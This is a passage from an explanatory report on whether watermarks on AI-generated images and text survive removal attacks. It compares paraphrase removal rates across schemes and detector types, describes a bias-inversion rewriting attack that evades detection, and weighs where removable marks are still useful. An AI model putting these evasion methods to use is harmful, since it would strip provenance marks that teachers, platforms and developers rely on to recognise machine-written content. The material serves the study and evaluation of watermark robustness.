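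A real attacker usually has the picture before querying the detector, and can submit altered versions until one passes. The theorem doesn't cover this. Lee and Chang also outline how an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers could probably recover both rotations, and they leave a defence to future work. Query limits would slow this attack, because the attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query.

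The guarantee also holds only if the attacker's change to the starting noise stays within a limit, and the size of that change may differ greatly from what a viewer notices. Cropping and enlarging a picture barely changes how it looks but scrambles the noise estimated from it, so the change exceeds any small limit. Lee and Chang tested added noise, compression and regeneration by another model, but not cropping.

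### How often rewriting removes a text watermark

For text, a single rewrite by another language model is much faster than a random walk. Milis and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model rephrase watermarked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The answers averaged 360 tokens. The table shows how often the watermark disappeared. The Maryland scheme favours words from a secret list.

| Watermark | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector that shows every token's score |
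|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Maryland, one key | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Maryland, two keys | 95% | 99% | 100% |

A yes-or-no detector helps the attacker mainly by letting them stop at the first version that passes as unwatermarked, which also keeps the text closer to the original. Similarly, the walks by Harel-Canada and colleagues succeeded in 26% of cases, and would have succeeded in 36% if the attacker could have stopped at the lowest detection score.

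Other experiments give very different rates. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after paraphrasing, the detector still found the mark in 35% of texts from one model and 57% from another. It also reports that the paraphrases were much closer to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt would be. In *Vaporizer* (2026), an older paraphrasing program removed SynthID's text watermark in only 14% of cases, and replacing words with synonyms removed it in 3–11%. Heavier synonym replacement caused many grammatical errors.

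Attacks designed to remove watermarks are much more effective. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) describes one that discourages the rewriting model from reusing the words most likely to carry the watermark. It requires neither access to the detector nor knowledge of the watermarking scheme. With GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter, the detector flagged only about 2% of the rewritten texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack was more effective than an earlier one that used a paraphraser trained against a known watermark, but it preserved meaning slightly less well.

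All these rewriters are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model should damage the text less, so the results probably overstate how much removing a watermark lowers quality. However, that model's provider may add its own watermark, which would leave the rewritten text recognisable as machine-written.

### Where a removable watermark is good enough

Defenders of watermarking reply that a mark needn't stop a determined attacker to be useful. Fairoze and colleagues cite the impossibility result to explain why they promise only that a signature survives in an intact passage. Zhang and colleagues themselves list uses for weak watermarks, such as tracing exact copies and keeping machine-written text out of training data.

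The reply is convincing where few people have a reason to remove the mark. A developer that filters its own model's output from new training data mostly deals with text that people copied without thinking about watermarks, and missing some of it does little harm. A social network that labels generated pictures is in a similar position when users post them unchanged, but it would still have to handle cropping, since many people crop pictures for ordinary reasons.

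The argument that removal takes too much computing time is weaker. The slowest random walks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tried took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps, which would put off most students. But a single rewrite with a small model takes seconds on an ordinary computer, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts can automate it, so the watermark mainly catches careless users. A teacher who finds a mark still has good evidence that a model wrote the essay, because removal attacks don't cause false alarms, but a missing mark doesn't show that the student wrote it.

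Zhang and colleagues' theorem deliberately covers attackers who can't write equally good answers themselves. An attacker with an unmarked model that is good enough for the task can use that model instead, and so has no watermark to remove.
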